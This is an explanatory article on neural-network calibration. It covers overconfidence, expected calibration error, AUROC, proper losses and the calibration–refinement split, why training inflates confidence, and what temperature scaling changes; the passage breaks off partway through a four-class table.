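# Is overconfidence always harmful? Calibration, accuracy and decisions in neural networks

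## What confidence, calibration and overconfidence mean

A neural network classifier sorts inputs into classes, such as messages into spam and not spam. With each answer, it usually outputs a probability that the answer is right. The network is overconfident when these probabilities are, on average, higher than the fraction of its answers that are right. If it assigns 95% to each answer in a large batch and 80% of them are right, it is overconfident by 15 percentage points on that batch. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that probability did not match accuracy in most of the image and text classifiers they tested. Many later papers study how to measure and remove these mismatches.

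Whether the mismatch does any harm depends on how the confidence is used. A program that uses only the top answer gets 80% of the batch right whether the network's confidence is 95% or 80%. But if a hospital sends every case with confidence below 90% to a doctor, the doctor sees none of the batch at 95% and all of it at 80%, even though the network gives the same answers.

### From raw scores to a confidence

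The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, a logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of $K$ classes into positive probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

With logits of 2, 1 and 0 for fox, wolf and dog, the softmax gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network's answer is the class with the largest probability, here fox, and its confidence is that probability, 0.67.

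Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the confidences unchanged, but multiplying them all by the same number can change the confidences a lot. Doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 keeps fox as the top answer and raises its confidence from 0.67 to 0.87. Temperature scaling, the best-known fix for overconfidence, uses this effect by dividing all the logits by one number. The softmax formula doesn't guarantee that foxes turn up in 67% of the cases where the network gives fox a confidence of 0.67. If they do, that is a result of training.

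### Calibration as a property of averages

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration by the condition

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

In a perfectly calibrated network, 80% of the answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right, and likewise at every other level. Calibration makes sense only for groups of answers. As Lane (2025) points out in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, a single answer is either right or wrong, so a confidence of 0.7 is always off by 0.3 or 0.7. But if seven out of ten such answers are right, the group is perfectly calibrated.

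A network can also be calibrated over a group of inputs while its confidence is wrong for parts of that group. Suppose a network outputs 0.80 for each of a thousand photographs, half of them sharp and half blurred, and gets all of the sharp ones and 60% of the blurred ones right. It is right 80% of the time and therefore calibrated at that level, but 0.80 is too low for the sharp photographs and too high for the blurred ones.

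In the statistical sense, overconfidence is miscalibration in one direction: confidence is higher than the observed rate of correct answers. In everyday speech, it means that a person was sure in a particular case and turned out to be wrong. A network that is calibrated at 0.95 still gets one answer in twenty wrong at that level, but those errors are not a sign of statistical overconfidence, because 0.95 confidence implies that error rate. In the batch with 95% confidence and 80% accuracy, confidence is inflated for the right answers as much as for the wrong ones. According to *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?*, a 2026 essay from ICLR Blogposts, the blog track of a machine-learning conference, this double meaning helps explain a common misreading. People hear that networks are overconfident on average and conclude, though it does not follow, that a network's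 confidence cannot indicate which answers are likely to be wrong.

A reliability diagram shows calibration by plotting accuracy on the vertical axis against confidence on the horizontal axis. Because a network rarely outputs the same confidence twice, the analyst groups predictions into bins, such as ten intervals of width 0.1, and plots the share of correct answers in each bin against the bin's average confidence. Points on the diagonal indicate calibration, points below it overconfidence, and points above it underconfidence. The same network can be overconfident in one range of confidence and underconfident in another.

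Guo and colleagues drew two such diagrams for CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small colour images in 100 classes. The points for a five-layer network with a 1998 design stay near the diagonal, while those for a more accurate 110-layer network with a 2016 design fall well below it. The diagrams don't show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large gap at a confidence of 0.3 may come from only a handful of images.

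### Expected calibration error

The usual summary of a reliability diagram in one number is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It averages the gaps between accuracy and confidence over the bins and weights each bin by its share of the predictions:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$, $n$ is the total number of predictions, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence within the bin.

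Take 100 predictions. The network gives 60 of them a confidence of 0.95, and 48 of these are right, an accuracy of 0.80. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.65, and 24 of these are right, an accuracy of 0.60. The gaps are 0.15 and 0.05, so

$$\mathrm{ECE} = 0.6 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.11.$$

On average, confidence and accuracy differ by 11 percentage points. For comparison, Guo and colleagues measured an ECE of 16.5% for the deep network on CIFAR-100 and 4.9% for the shallow one.

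The absolute value in the formula removes the direction of the error. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) recovers it by splitting calibration error into a part from overconfidence and a part from underconfidence, which add up to the total. In the example, both gaps are due to overconfidence, so it accounts for the full 0.11.

ECE has well-known weaknesses, and Lane lists seven. The most important in practice is that its value depends on the bins. If 30 of the 40 answers at 0.65 in the example were right, the network would be underconfident there by 0.10. With two bins, the ECE would be 0.13. With one bin, the average confidence would be 0.83 and the accuracy 0.78, so the ECE would drop to 0.05 because the underconfidence would cancel part of the overconfidence. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, describe this cancellation and found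 that the ranking of recalibration methods changes with the choice of metric. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, measured one confidence signal on one set of questions and got an ECE of 0.050 with 15 bins and 0.034 with 10. Berta and colleagues also note that, on a finite sample, chance makes the binned estimate come out above zero even for a perfectly calibrated model.

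ECE also usually covers only the top class. It doesn't distinguish between two networks that both give "benign" a probability of 0.70, even if one assigns the remaining 0.30 to a harmless rash and the other to a melanoma. Stricter definitions cover every class. Class-wise calibration requires each class's probability to match that class's frequency. Full calibration requires this of the entire vector of probabilities at once, which is very hard to check when there are many classes.

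### Discrimination, and why calibration does not supply it

Suppose a different model assigns confidences to the same 100 answers. It outputs 0.72 regardless of the input, because 72 of the 100 answers are right. Its ECE is zero, but its confidence can't help identify the 28 mistakes because it is the same for every answer.

What this model lacks is discrimination, the degree to which confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, whatever its absolute values. The standard measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. Draw one correct and one wrong answer at random, and bet that the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins. In the notation of Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, with $C^+$ for the confidence of the correct answer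 and $C^-$ for that of the wrong one,

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(C^+ > C^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(C^+ = C^-).$$

Ties count as half, so the constant model scores 0.5, the same as random ranking on average. A score of 1 means every correct answer ranks above every wrong one.

The overconfident network is better than the constant one at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones. Its 72 correct and 28 wrong answers form 2,016 pairs. In 768 of them the correct answer has a confidence of 0.95 and the wrong one 0.65. Another 960 are ties, which count as half, so the AUROC is (768 + 480) / 2,016, or about 0.62. Replacing 0.95 with 0.80 and 0.65 with 0.60 removes the overconfidence and lowers the ECE from 0.11 to zero. It doesn't make the errors any easier to pick out, because the answers keep the same ranking and the AUROC stays at 0.62.

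An AUROC of 0.62 is low for an image classifier. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023) reports AUROCs from 0.77 to 0.88 across 523 classifiers on ImageNet, a large benchmark of photographs. It also reports roughly 0.6 to 0.75 for people's confidence in their own answers, but on other tasks, so the comparison is loose.

Something close to the constant model also occurs in practice. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained a language model with a reward for stating accurate confidences in words. Its ECE fell during training, but its AUROC did not rise. The model had shifted probability among a few confidence values it used often until its average confidence matched its accuracy, without learning to give its wrong answers lower confidence. The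 lower ECE therefore meant little improvement for uses that depend on picking out errors, such as abstaining on doubtful cases.

### Proper losses

Calibration and discrimination are separate properties, and a proper loss responds to both. A loss is proper if its expected value is lowest when the stated probabilities are the true ones, and strictly proper if no other probabilities do equally well. Two common losses, cross-entropy and the Brier score, are strictly proper. Cross-entropy, or negative log-likelihood, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true class. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcome, with 1 for what happened and 0 for what did not.

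If an answer has a true 0.80 chance of being right, and only the event "the answer is correct" is scored, stating a confidence of 0.80 gives an expected Brier score of 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. Stating 0.95 gives 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.95² = 0.1825. The increase, 0.0225, is the square of the excess confidence, 0.15. Expected cross-entropy rises from 0.50 to 0.64. Cross-entropy penalizes confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score does, and it goes to infinity if the network gives the true class a probability of zero.

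The table applies the Brier score, in this right-or-wrong form, to the three sets of confidences for the same 100 answers.

| Confidences | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.2065 |
| 0.80 and 0.60 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.1920 |
| 0.72 throughout | 0 | 0.50 | 0.2016 |

The calibrated version of the network scores best. The original network scores slightly worse than the constant model, even though its confidence carries some information about its errors and the constant model's carries none. In this case, overconfidence lowers the score more than that information raises it.

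Lane describes a standard decomposition that explains these numbers. The constant model's 0.2016 is the uncertainty in the outcomes. For the network, the decomposition subtracts 0.0096 from that uncertainty and adds 0.0145 for miscalibration. The 0.0096 is the network's resolution, which it gets by sorting the answers into a group that is right more often and a group that is right less often. Recalibration can remove only the miscalibration term. The 0.1920 left is the refinement error, the part of a proper loss that remains after the best possible recalibration.

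In practice, a confidence signal can be strong on one of these parts and weak on another. Ghosh and colleagues compared several signals from small language models on 842 questions, including the model's verbal rating of its certainty, which they had mapped to probabilities and calibrated, and the agreement among ten sampled answers. With 15 bins, the verbal rating had the better ECE, 0.037 against 0.070, mainly because its values clustered near the models' overall accuracy. Agreement had twice the resolution and the better Brier score, 0.147 against 0.171, so choosing between the two by ECE alone would have favored the less informative signal.

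Classifiers are commonly trained on cross-entropy. Guo and colleagues note that, in expectation, only the true probabilities minimise this loss, but Brom and Weigang stress that this property of the objective does not guarantee that a trained model will be calibrated on new data. The deep network with the 16.5% calibration error, for example, was trained on cross-entropy.

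## Why training for accuracy can make a network overconfident

Training minimizes cross-entropy on the training examples only. A large network can eventually classify all of them correctly, and training can then lower the loss further by enlarging the logits, which raises the network's confidence. The network still makes mistakes on new inputs, so its confidence on them can exceed its accuracy.

### Confidence keeps rising after accuracy levels off

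With two classes, the softmax depends only on the margin $m$, the logit of the true class minus the logit of the other one. A positive margin means a correct answer, and the cross-entropy on that example is

$$\ell(m) = \ln(1 + e^{-m}).$$

The loss falls as the margin grows but never reaches zero. Its slope is $-(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the network assigns to the true class, so training keeps pushing the margin up, though more weakly as $p$ approaches 1. Once every training example has a positive margin, doubling all the logits lowers the loss on every example without changing any predictions.

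Suppose a network is right on 90% of inputs it was not trained on. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume its two logits always differ by the same amount.

| Difference between logits | Confidence | Loss on training examples, all correct | Loss on new inputs, 90% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.127 | 0.327 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.418 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 0.800 |

From row to row, the training loss falls and the loss on new inputs rises, while accuracy stays the same. The logit difference that minimizes the loss on new inputs is ln 9, about 2.2, which gives a confidence of exactly 0.90. Beyond that point, the loss on correct answers can fall only slightly further, while the loss on each wrong answer is roughly equal to the logit difference.

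*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) proves that training can cause overconfidence in logistic regression, a classifier that turns one weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. The labels are noisy, so no classifier can always be right on new data, but there are enough features to separate the training examples perfectly. As gradient descent continues, the direction of the weight vector settles while its length grows without limit. The predicted labels depend only on the direction, but confidence also depends on the length. At convergence, the expected loss on new data is infinite and the calibration error does not shrink to zero. If training stops at the right moment, the predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the sample grows. The theorem does not provide a way to find that moment in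 practice, because it depends on the true weights, which are unknown.

A similar pattern appears in deep networks. In *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022) trained a small Vision Transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, on 10,000 synthetic pictures of cars and trucks. For roughly the first thousand batches, its ECE stayed below 0.05 on both training and test images, even though its test error was still high. Training and test ECE then diverged, with test ECE rising while test error kept falling for a while. By batch 4,032, the network put most of its predictions in the highest confidence bin, and its test ECE was close to its test error. The two converge because, when confidence is 1 on every prediction, the gap between confidence and accuracy equals the error rate.

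Across several architectures, Carrell and colleagues found that

$$|\text{test ECE} - \text{training ECE}| \le |\text{test error} - \text{training error}|.$$

Training ECE was close to zero in most of their runs, so a network that did about as well on test images as on training images was also close to calibrated. When they trained a network on fresh images in every pass instead of reusing the same 10,000, its test ECE stayed at or below about 0.05. They present the inequality as an empirical pattern with exceptions.

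Calibration on the training set is therefore weak evidence of calibration elsewhere. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (Morosini, Gjika and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case in a small network trained on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of colour images in ten classes. With Muon, an optimizer that evens out the size of each update across directions, training margins were unusually large and training ECE fell almost to zero, but the network was severely overconfident on test images. The paper derives a bound on ECE that averages a term containing $e^{-m}$ over the examples, where $m$ is the smallest margin in a small neighborhood of the input. As logits grow, this term shrinks for examples safely on the right side of the decision boundary and grows for those on the wrong side, which include every test error.

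Growing logits can improve calibration when a network is underconfident. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) points out that higher confidence then narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy. In the first row of the table, confidence is 0.88 and accuracy is 0.90, so a little more logit growth would bring them closer.

### The 2017 evidence on depth, width and regularization

Guo and colleagues gave an early version of this explanation for the overconfidence they had measured. They varied four aspects of their networks, mostly on CIFAR-100. Adding layers or widening them reduced classification error in many cases but raised ECE substantially, although even the smallest networks were somewhat miscalibrated. Batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network to make training more stable, slightly improved a six-layer network's accuracy but worsened its calibration, whatever the other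 training settings were.

The fourth factor was weight decay, a penalty on large weights. As the researchers strengthened the penalty on a 110-layer network, calibration kept improving well past the point of best accuracy. This fits the mechanism above, since large weights can produce large logits, and designers at the time were using less weight decay than their predecessors. But the experiments changed whole training runs, not just logit size, and the researchers write that they "cannot claim causality".

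In one training run, Guo and colleagues cut the learning rate tenfold at epoch 250 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), and both the error and the cross-entropy on test images dropped immediately. Over the following epochs, test error fell from 29% to 27%, but test cross-entropy rose again, so the network was overfitting by that measure even as it classified more images correctly.

### Splitting the loss into calibration error and refinement error

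A proper loss can rise while classification improves because it is the sum of a calibration error and a refinement error, as with the Brier scores in the previous section. Let $f(X)$ be the probabilities a network states for an input $X$, and let $C$ be the true class frequencies among all inputs that receive those same probabilities. For a proper loss $\ell$ and true class $Y$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X),Y)] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[d(f(X),C)]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[e(C)]}_{\text{refinement error}}$$

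Here $d(f(X),C)$ is the extra loss from predicting $f(X)$ when the frequencies are $C$, and $e(C)$ is the loss that remains even if the network predicts $C$. For cross-entropy, $d$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and $e$ is the entropy of $C$.

The split itself is old. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, proved that, for any proper loss, the second term is exactly what the best recalibration leaves:

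$$\text{refinement error} = \min_g \, \mathbb{E}[\ell(g(f(X)),Y)]$$

The minimum is taken over all functions $g$ that map stated probabilities to new ones. Since $g$ depends only on the network's output, it must assign the same new probabilities to all inputs with the same output. Within such a group, a proper loss is lowest when the stated probabilities equal the group's frequencies, so the best $g$ replaces $f(X)$ with $C$. This removes the calibration error and leaves the refinement error.

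The 100 answers from the previous section can be used to split cross-entropy into refinement error and calibration error. With confidences of 0.95 and 0.65, the average loss on whether each answer is right is 0.655. Replacing those confidences with the observed frequencies of correct answers, 0.80 and 0.60, lowers the loss to 0.569. This remaining loss is the refinement error, and the reduction of 0.086 is the calibration error.

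Splitting the loss into calibration error and refinement error may explain the 2017 training run. If calibration error grows faster than refinement error shrinks, the total loss rises even though the network is getting better at telling the classes apart. Berta and colleagues estimated both errors after each epoch for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 and found that each was lowest at a different epoch. The epoch with the lowest total loss minimized neither error, so the researchers propose choosing the epoch by refinement error alone.

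### Expertise and confidence in a two-class model

Berta and colleagues also analyzed a model simple enough to work out by hand. It has two equally common classes, A and B, whose inputs follow Gaussian distributions with opposite means and the same covariance. A linear classifier computes one logit, $w^\top x$, and answers A if the logit is positive.

Let $n$ be the standard deviation of the logit within a class. It is the norm of the weight vector, measured relative to the spread of the data, so it doubles when the weights double. Dividing the logit by $n$ gives a standardized score $s$ with a standard deviation of 1 in each class and a mean of $a/2$ in class A and $-a/2$ in class B. The distance between these means is $a$, which the paper calls the expertise level. It depends on the direction of the weights but not on their length.

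An input from class A produces an error if its score falls below zero, and class B is the mirror image, so the error rate is

$$\text{error} = \Phi(-a/2),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The norm does not appear in it. To find the correct probability for a given score, compare the heights of the two Gaussian curves at $s$. The logarithm of their ratio is

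$$\frac{(s+a/2)^2 - (s-a/2)^2}{2} = a\,s.$$

The correct logit is therefore $a\,s$, and the classifier's logit is $n\,s$. The two agree for every input exactly when $n = a$. The classifier is overconfident when $n > a$ and underconfident when $n < a$.

For example, if $a = 1.5$ and $n = 3$, the error rate is Φ(−0.75), or about 22.7%. An input with a score of 1 gets a logit of 3 and a confidence of 0.95, but its correct logit is 1.5 and its correct probability is 0.82. Dividing every logit by a temperature of $T = n/a = 2$ corrects the confidence for every input. The answers stay the same because halving a logit doesn't change its sign.

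The model can also reproduce a training run in which error and loss move in opposite directions. Suppose an early version of the classifier has $a = n = 1.4$, and further training slightly improves the direction of its weights and greatly increases their length.

| Classifier | $a$ | $n$ | Error | Average confidence | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 1.4 | 1.4 | 24.2% | 75.8% | 0.495 |
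| Late in training | 1.5 | 3.0 | 22.7% | 86.9% | 0.550 |
| Late, with $T = 2$ | 1.5 | 1.5 | 22.7% | 77.3% | 0.472 |

The error falls from the first row to the second, but the cross-entropy rises. Someone who judged by loss alone would keep the early classifier. The third row shows that the late classifier is better on every measure once its logits have the right scale. Only 0.472 of its 0.550 loss is refinement error.

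Real logits rarely follow two neat Gaussians. Even in this model, if the classes differ in size or their means are not opposite, correcting the logit would require adding a constant as well as rescaling. The order in which calibration error and refinement error reach their minimums can also differ. Berta and colleagues varied the strength of a penalty on the weights in a high-dimensional version of the model, where weakening the penalty acts similarly to training longer. When most features were about equally informative, calibration error almost always reached its minimum first, as it tends to in computer vision. When there were a few informative features among many poor ones, refinement error reached its minimum first.

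### Whether accuracy and calibration trade off

Greater accuracy doesn't always require worse calibration, although the 2017 results might suggest that it does. In the Gaussian model, the third row has both the lower error and the correct confidence. In the logistic regression problem that Wu and colleagues studied, accuracy and calibration can even get worse together. In a simulation with 2,000 features and 1,000 training examples, both the error rate and the loss on new data rose once gradient descent began to fit the training set perfectly. Stopping earlier improved both the accuracy and the predicted probabilities.

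Later networks did not continue the trend of 2017 either. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared newer image classifiers and found that the most recent ones, especially those without convolutions (filters that slide across an image), were among the best calibrated. These included Vision Transformers, which were also highly accurate. Within families of models, however, higher accuracy still came with slightly worse calibration. On ImageNet, the largest Vision Transformer was far more accurate than a much smaller one (11.8% error against 19.4%) but very slightly worse calibrated (an ECE of 0.017 against 0.010).

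One likely reason for the change is how these models are trained. Berta and colleagues note that large models trained with only one pass over a huge dataset tend to be roughly calibrated, since they have less opportunity to overfit individual examples. Fine-tuning, which trains such a model further on a smaller dataset, usually involves repeated passes, which bring back the risk of overconfidence. The inequality between calibration and error gaps also suggests that a network has little room to become overconfident if it performs as well on new data as on its training data.

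The next challenge to the 2017 picture came from the opposite direction. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared three recent image models, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, with three older ones on ImageNet. The recent models were more accurate and had higher calibration errors, but the errors came from underconfidence. The authors describe this as a growing trade-off between accuracy and calibration. Their main example compares ConvNeXt with a Vision Transformer, before and after temperature scaling on held-out images:

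| Model | Accuracy | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 86.2% | 0.094 | 0.016 |
| Vision Transformer | 81.8% | 0.038 | 0.021 |

After each model is scaled with its own temperature, ConvNeXt, the more accurate of the two, also has a slightly lower ECE. Most of its calibration error came from logits that were too small, and rescaling them did not reduce its accuracy. The trade-off between accuracy and calibration therefore remains only for users who can't recalibrate, and for them the more accurate model is underconfident.

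Six models cannot show what caused the underconfidence, because they differ in architecture, pretraining data and training procedure all at once. Hekler and colleagues leave the cause open, but the possible causes they list include heavy regularization and data augmentation, which alters training images so that a network never sees quite the same one twice. Both would counteract the logit growth described above.

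In their other experiments, calibration depended heavily on the data. The ECE of the recent models fell by 0.022 to 0.037 on ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set on which all the models make more errors. It fell because harder data raise confidence relative to accuracy, which offset part of the models' initial underconfidence, not because the models estimated their own accuracy any better. The researchers also fine-tuned several of the architectures on four sets of medical images, ranging from 780 breast ultrasounds to more than 109,000 retinal scans. On these images, the convolutional networks (ConvNeXt and the much older ResNet) were both more accurate and better calibrated than the transformers, so the ImageNet trade-off did not carry over.

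ECE is also an unreliable basis for such claims. Minderer and colleagues found that whether more accurate models appear better or worse calibrated can depend on the number of bins. A sounder comparison measures how much recalibration reduces a proper loss, which follows directly from the split into calibration and refinement error. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure in a benchmark of nearly 2,000 recalibration experiments that includes predictions collected by Hekler's group.

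Newer results outside image classification are mixed. *Beyond Accuracy*, a 2026 study of five large pretrained models for forecasting time series, found them better calibrated than two strong baselines and not systematically over- or underconfident. In reinforcement learning of language models, *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves that when a model is overconfident, the update that most improves accuracy conflicts with the one that most improves calibration. The final model could still do well on both, since this conflict is between updates at a single training step.

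Two other 2026 papers obtained such models by changing the training. Morosini and colleagues added a term to the loss that takes margins into account, which improved calibration on test images without losing accuracy. Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera (2026), in *Calibration in One Go*, kept ordinary cross-entropy and the ordinary training set, but made the part of the network that sets the final probabilities learn more slowly than the rest. They trained 101-layer networks from scratch on three image benchmarks, including CIFAR-100, where the 2017 networks had been markedly overconfident. Their single training run generally matched or beat ordinary training followed by separate recalibration on accuracy, cross-entropy and Brier score. The main exception was on CIFAR-10, where one of the more flexible recalibration methods did better with its own held-out data. The simplest variant, which only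 slows the existing final layer, performed about as well as those with extra parameters.

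## What temperature scaling changes and what it leaves alone

Temperature scaling corrects a network's confidence after training has finished. It divides every logit by one positive number, the temperature $T$, before applying the softmax:

$$p_k^{(T)} = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 shrinks the differences between logits and lowers confidence. A temperature below 1 does the opposite, and $T = 1$ changes nothing. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) traces the idea back to a 1958 test of whether a two-class model's probabilities are too extreme. Language models also divide logits by $T$ when they generate text, but the user usually sets $T$ by hand instead of fitting it to data.

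### Fitting the temperature

The procedure that Guo and colleagues popularized has four steps:

1. Train the network as usual, then freeze its weights.
2. Run it on labelled examples that were not part of the training set, and store the logits and the true classes.
3. Find the $T > 0$ that gives the lowest average cross-entropy on these examples.
4. Divide the logits of every new input by that $T$.

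Step 3 is an easy search because only one number varies. Mattei and Loureiro show that the loss is a convex function of $1/T$, with a single minimum as long as the network gets at least one held-out example wrong. Guo and colleagues needed about ten iterations of a standard solver, which took a fraction of a second. The method also works with only the network's probabilities, because their logarithms differ from the logits by the same amount for every class, and such a shift doesn't change the softmax's output.

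At the best temperature, two averages over the $n$ held-out examples are equal:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i z_{i,y_i} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \sum_k p^{(T)}_{i,k}\, z_{i,k}$$

The left side is the average logit of the true class $y_i$. The right side is what that average would be if the scaled probabilities were correct. An overconfident network puts too much probability on its largest logits, so the right side is too big at $T = 1$, and raising $T$ brings it down.

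In the two-class network from the previous section, the logits always differ by 4, confidence is 0.98 and accuracy is 90%. If the chosen class has a logit of 4 and the other class 0, the left side is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 and the right side is four times the confidence. The two sides are equal when confidence is 0.90, which requires a temperature of 4 / ln 9, or about 1.82.

One temperature fixes this network completely because all its answers have the same logit difference. One temperature also fixed every input in the Gaussian model, but usually it can't correct every answer exactly. If the 100 answers from the first section come from a two-class task, a temperature of 2.12 lowers the confidence of the 60 answers at 0.95 to their accuracy of 0.80, while 1.53 is enough to lower the 40 answers at 0.65 to 0.60. Cross-entropy is lowest at 2.09, close to the first group's temperature because that group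 is larger and has larger logits. The new confidences are 0.804 and 0.574. ECE falls from 0.11 to 0.013, and the 40 less certain answers end up slightly underconfident. The remaining error can be larger when classes overlap.

Even so, fitting this one number often removes much of the calibration error. When Guo and colleagues fitted the temperature for the 110-layer network on 5,000 held-out CIFAR-100 images, ECE on the test images fell from 16.5% to 1.3%. The improvement depends on new data resembling the held-out data. In the recent image models that Hekler and colleagues tested, temperature scaling worked much less well on severely corrupted photographs than on ordinary ones.

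The fit can also fail if the held-out set contains no errors. Lowering $T$ then always lowers the loss, so the fitted $T$ approaches zero and every confidence approaches 1. With a small held-out set, an accurate network can get every example right by luck, and temperature scaling then makes it more overconfident. Mattei and Loureiro suggest either requiring $T \ge 1$ or adding slight regularization. Requiring $T \ge 1$ is simple, but it rules out correcting an underconfident network.

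### The order of the classes never changes

Take the doubled logits from the first section: 4 for fox, 2 for wolf and 0 for dog. A temperature of 2 reverses the doubling:

| Temperature | Fox | Wolf | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.0003 |
| 1 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 2 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 10 | 0.402 | 0.329 | 0.269 |

As $T$ grows, the probabilities approach one third each. As $T$ approaches zero, the probability of fox approaches one. In every row, fox is the most probable class, followed by wolf and then dog.

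Suppose class $a$ has a larger logit than class $b$. Dividing both logits by the same positive temperature $T$ keeps $z_a/T$ above $z_b/T$. The exponential function is increasing, so $e^{z_a/T}$ is larger than $e^{z_b/T}$. The softmax then divides both by the same sum, so $p_a^{(T)}$ is larger than $p_b^{(T)}$. Classes with equal logits still have equal probabilities.

The top answer is therefore the same at every temperature, and so is accuracy. Guo and colleagues measured a test error of 27.83% on CIFAR-100 both before and after scaling. The share of images whose true class is among the top five also stays the same, because those five classes don't change. Temperature does change the ratios between class probabilities. At $T = 1$, fox is 7.39 times as probable as wolf. At $T = 2$, the ratio is the square root of that, 2.72.

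Mattei and Loureiro also proved a converse. If a method replaces the logits $z$ with $Wz + b$, where $W$ is a matrix and $b$ a list of shifts, one per class, and keeps the top answer for every possible set of logits, it must give the same probabilities as temperature scaling. The shifts in $b$ can't affect the probabilities of such a method. When all the logits are zero, the classes are tied, and they stay tied only if $b$ adds the same amount to each, which the softmax ignores. Similar reasoning about other ties shows that $W$ can only multiply all the logits by one positive number and add the same amount to each. A more flexible method that always keeps the top answer therefore has to be nonlinear.

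Temperature scaling also leaves the refinement error unchanged. That error depends only on which inputs share the same probabilities, and scaling does not change these groups, because the original probabilities can be recovered from the scaled ones and $T$. On CIFAR-100, scaling reduced the 110-layer network's test cross-entropy from 1.50 to 1.04 without adding any information about the images.

Temperature scaling changes the average probability of each class over a dataset, and not always as expected. Suppose that half the inputs favor class A by a logit difference of 16 and the other half favor class B by 4. At $T = 1$, the average probability of A is 0.51. At $T = 4$, it is 0.63, even though each probability has moved closer to one half and the top answers still split evenly. Mattei and Loureiro warn of this effect, which matters to anyone who estimates how common a class is by adding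 up a model's probabilities.

### With two classes, the order of the examples survives too

Class order ranks the possible classes for one input, while example order ranks different inputs, such as two photographs, by how confident the network is about each. An abstention rule depends on example order, which determines the answers it withholds first.

With two classes, the confidence depends on a single number, the gap $g$ between the larger and the smaller logit:

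$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g/T}}$$

If one input has a larger gap than another, it has the higher confidence at every temperature $T$. Temperature scaling therefore keeps the same ranking of inputs by confidence. AUROC depends only on this ranking, so it doesn't change, and the accuracy of the most confident half of the answers, or of any other top share, doesn't change either.

*Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models that moderate content, reports that all the general-purpose models it covers were overconfident, with fitted temperatures from 2.7 to 9.0. Temperature scaling cut their ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6 but did not change which items the models would send to a human reviewer first. The paper attributes this to temperature scaling being monotone, which is enough to keep the items in the same order when a model can only flag an item or let it through.

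Rounding creates a small exception. In single-precision arithmetic, logit gaps of 20 and 30 both give a confidence of exactly 1, so the two inputs are tied. At $T = 3$, their confidences are 0.9987 and 0.99995, so a program that ranks inputs by stored confidence no longer ties them, even though scaling has not changed the underlying order.

### With three or more classes, examples can change places

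Descriptions of temperature scaling often do not distinguish the order of classes within one input from the order of inputs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), for example, states that the method preserves the "ranking" of predictions because the top class does not change. This is correct for the classes of one input, but a reader could easily think it also applies to the ranking of inputs. *PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction* (2020) had already pointed out that the order is fixed only within a single input.

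The reason is that, with $K$ classes, confidence depends on $K - 1$ gaps. If $g_j$ is the gap between the top logit and the logit of rival $j$, then

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j e^{-g_j/T}}$$

Two inputs can have similar confidence even if one has a single strong competing class and the other has several weak ones. Changing the temperature affects their confidence differently.

Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks*, give an example with four classes. The network assigns these probabilities to three images:

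| Image | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.450 | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.050 |
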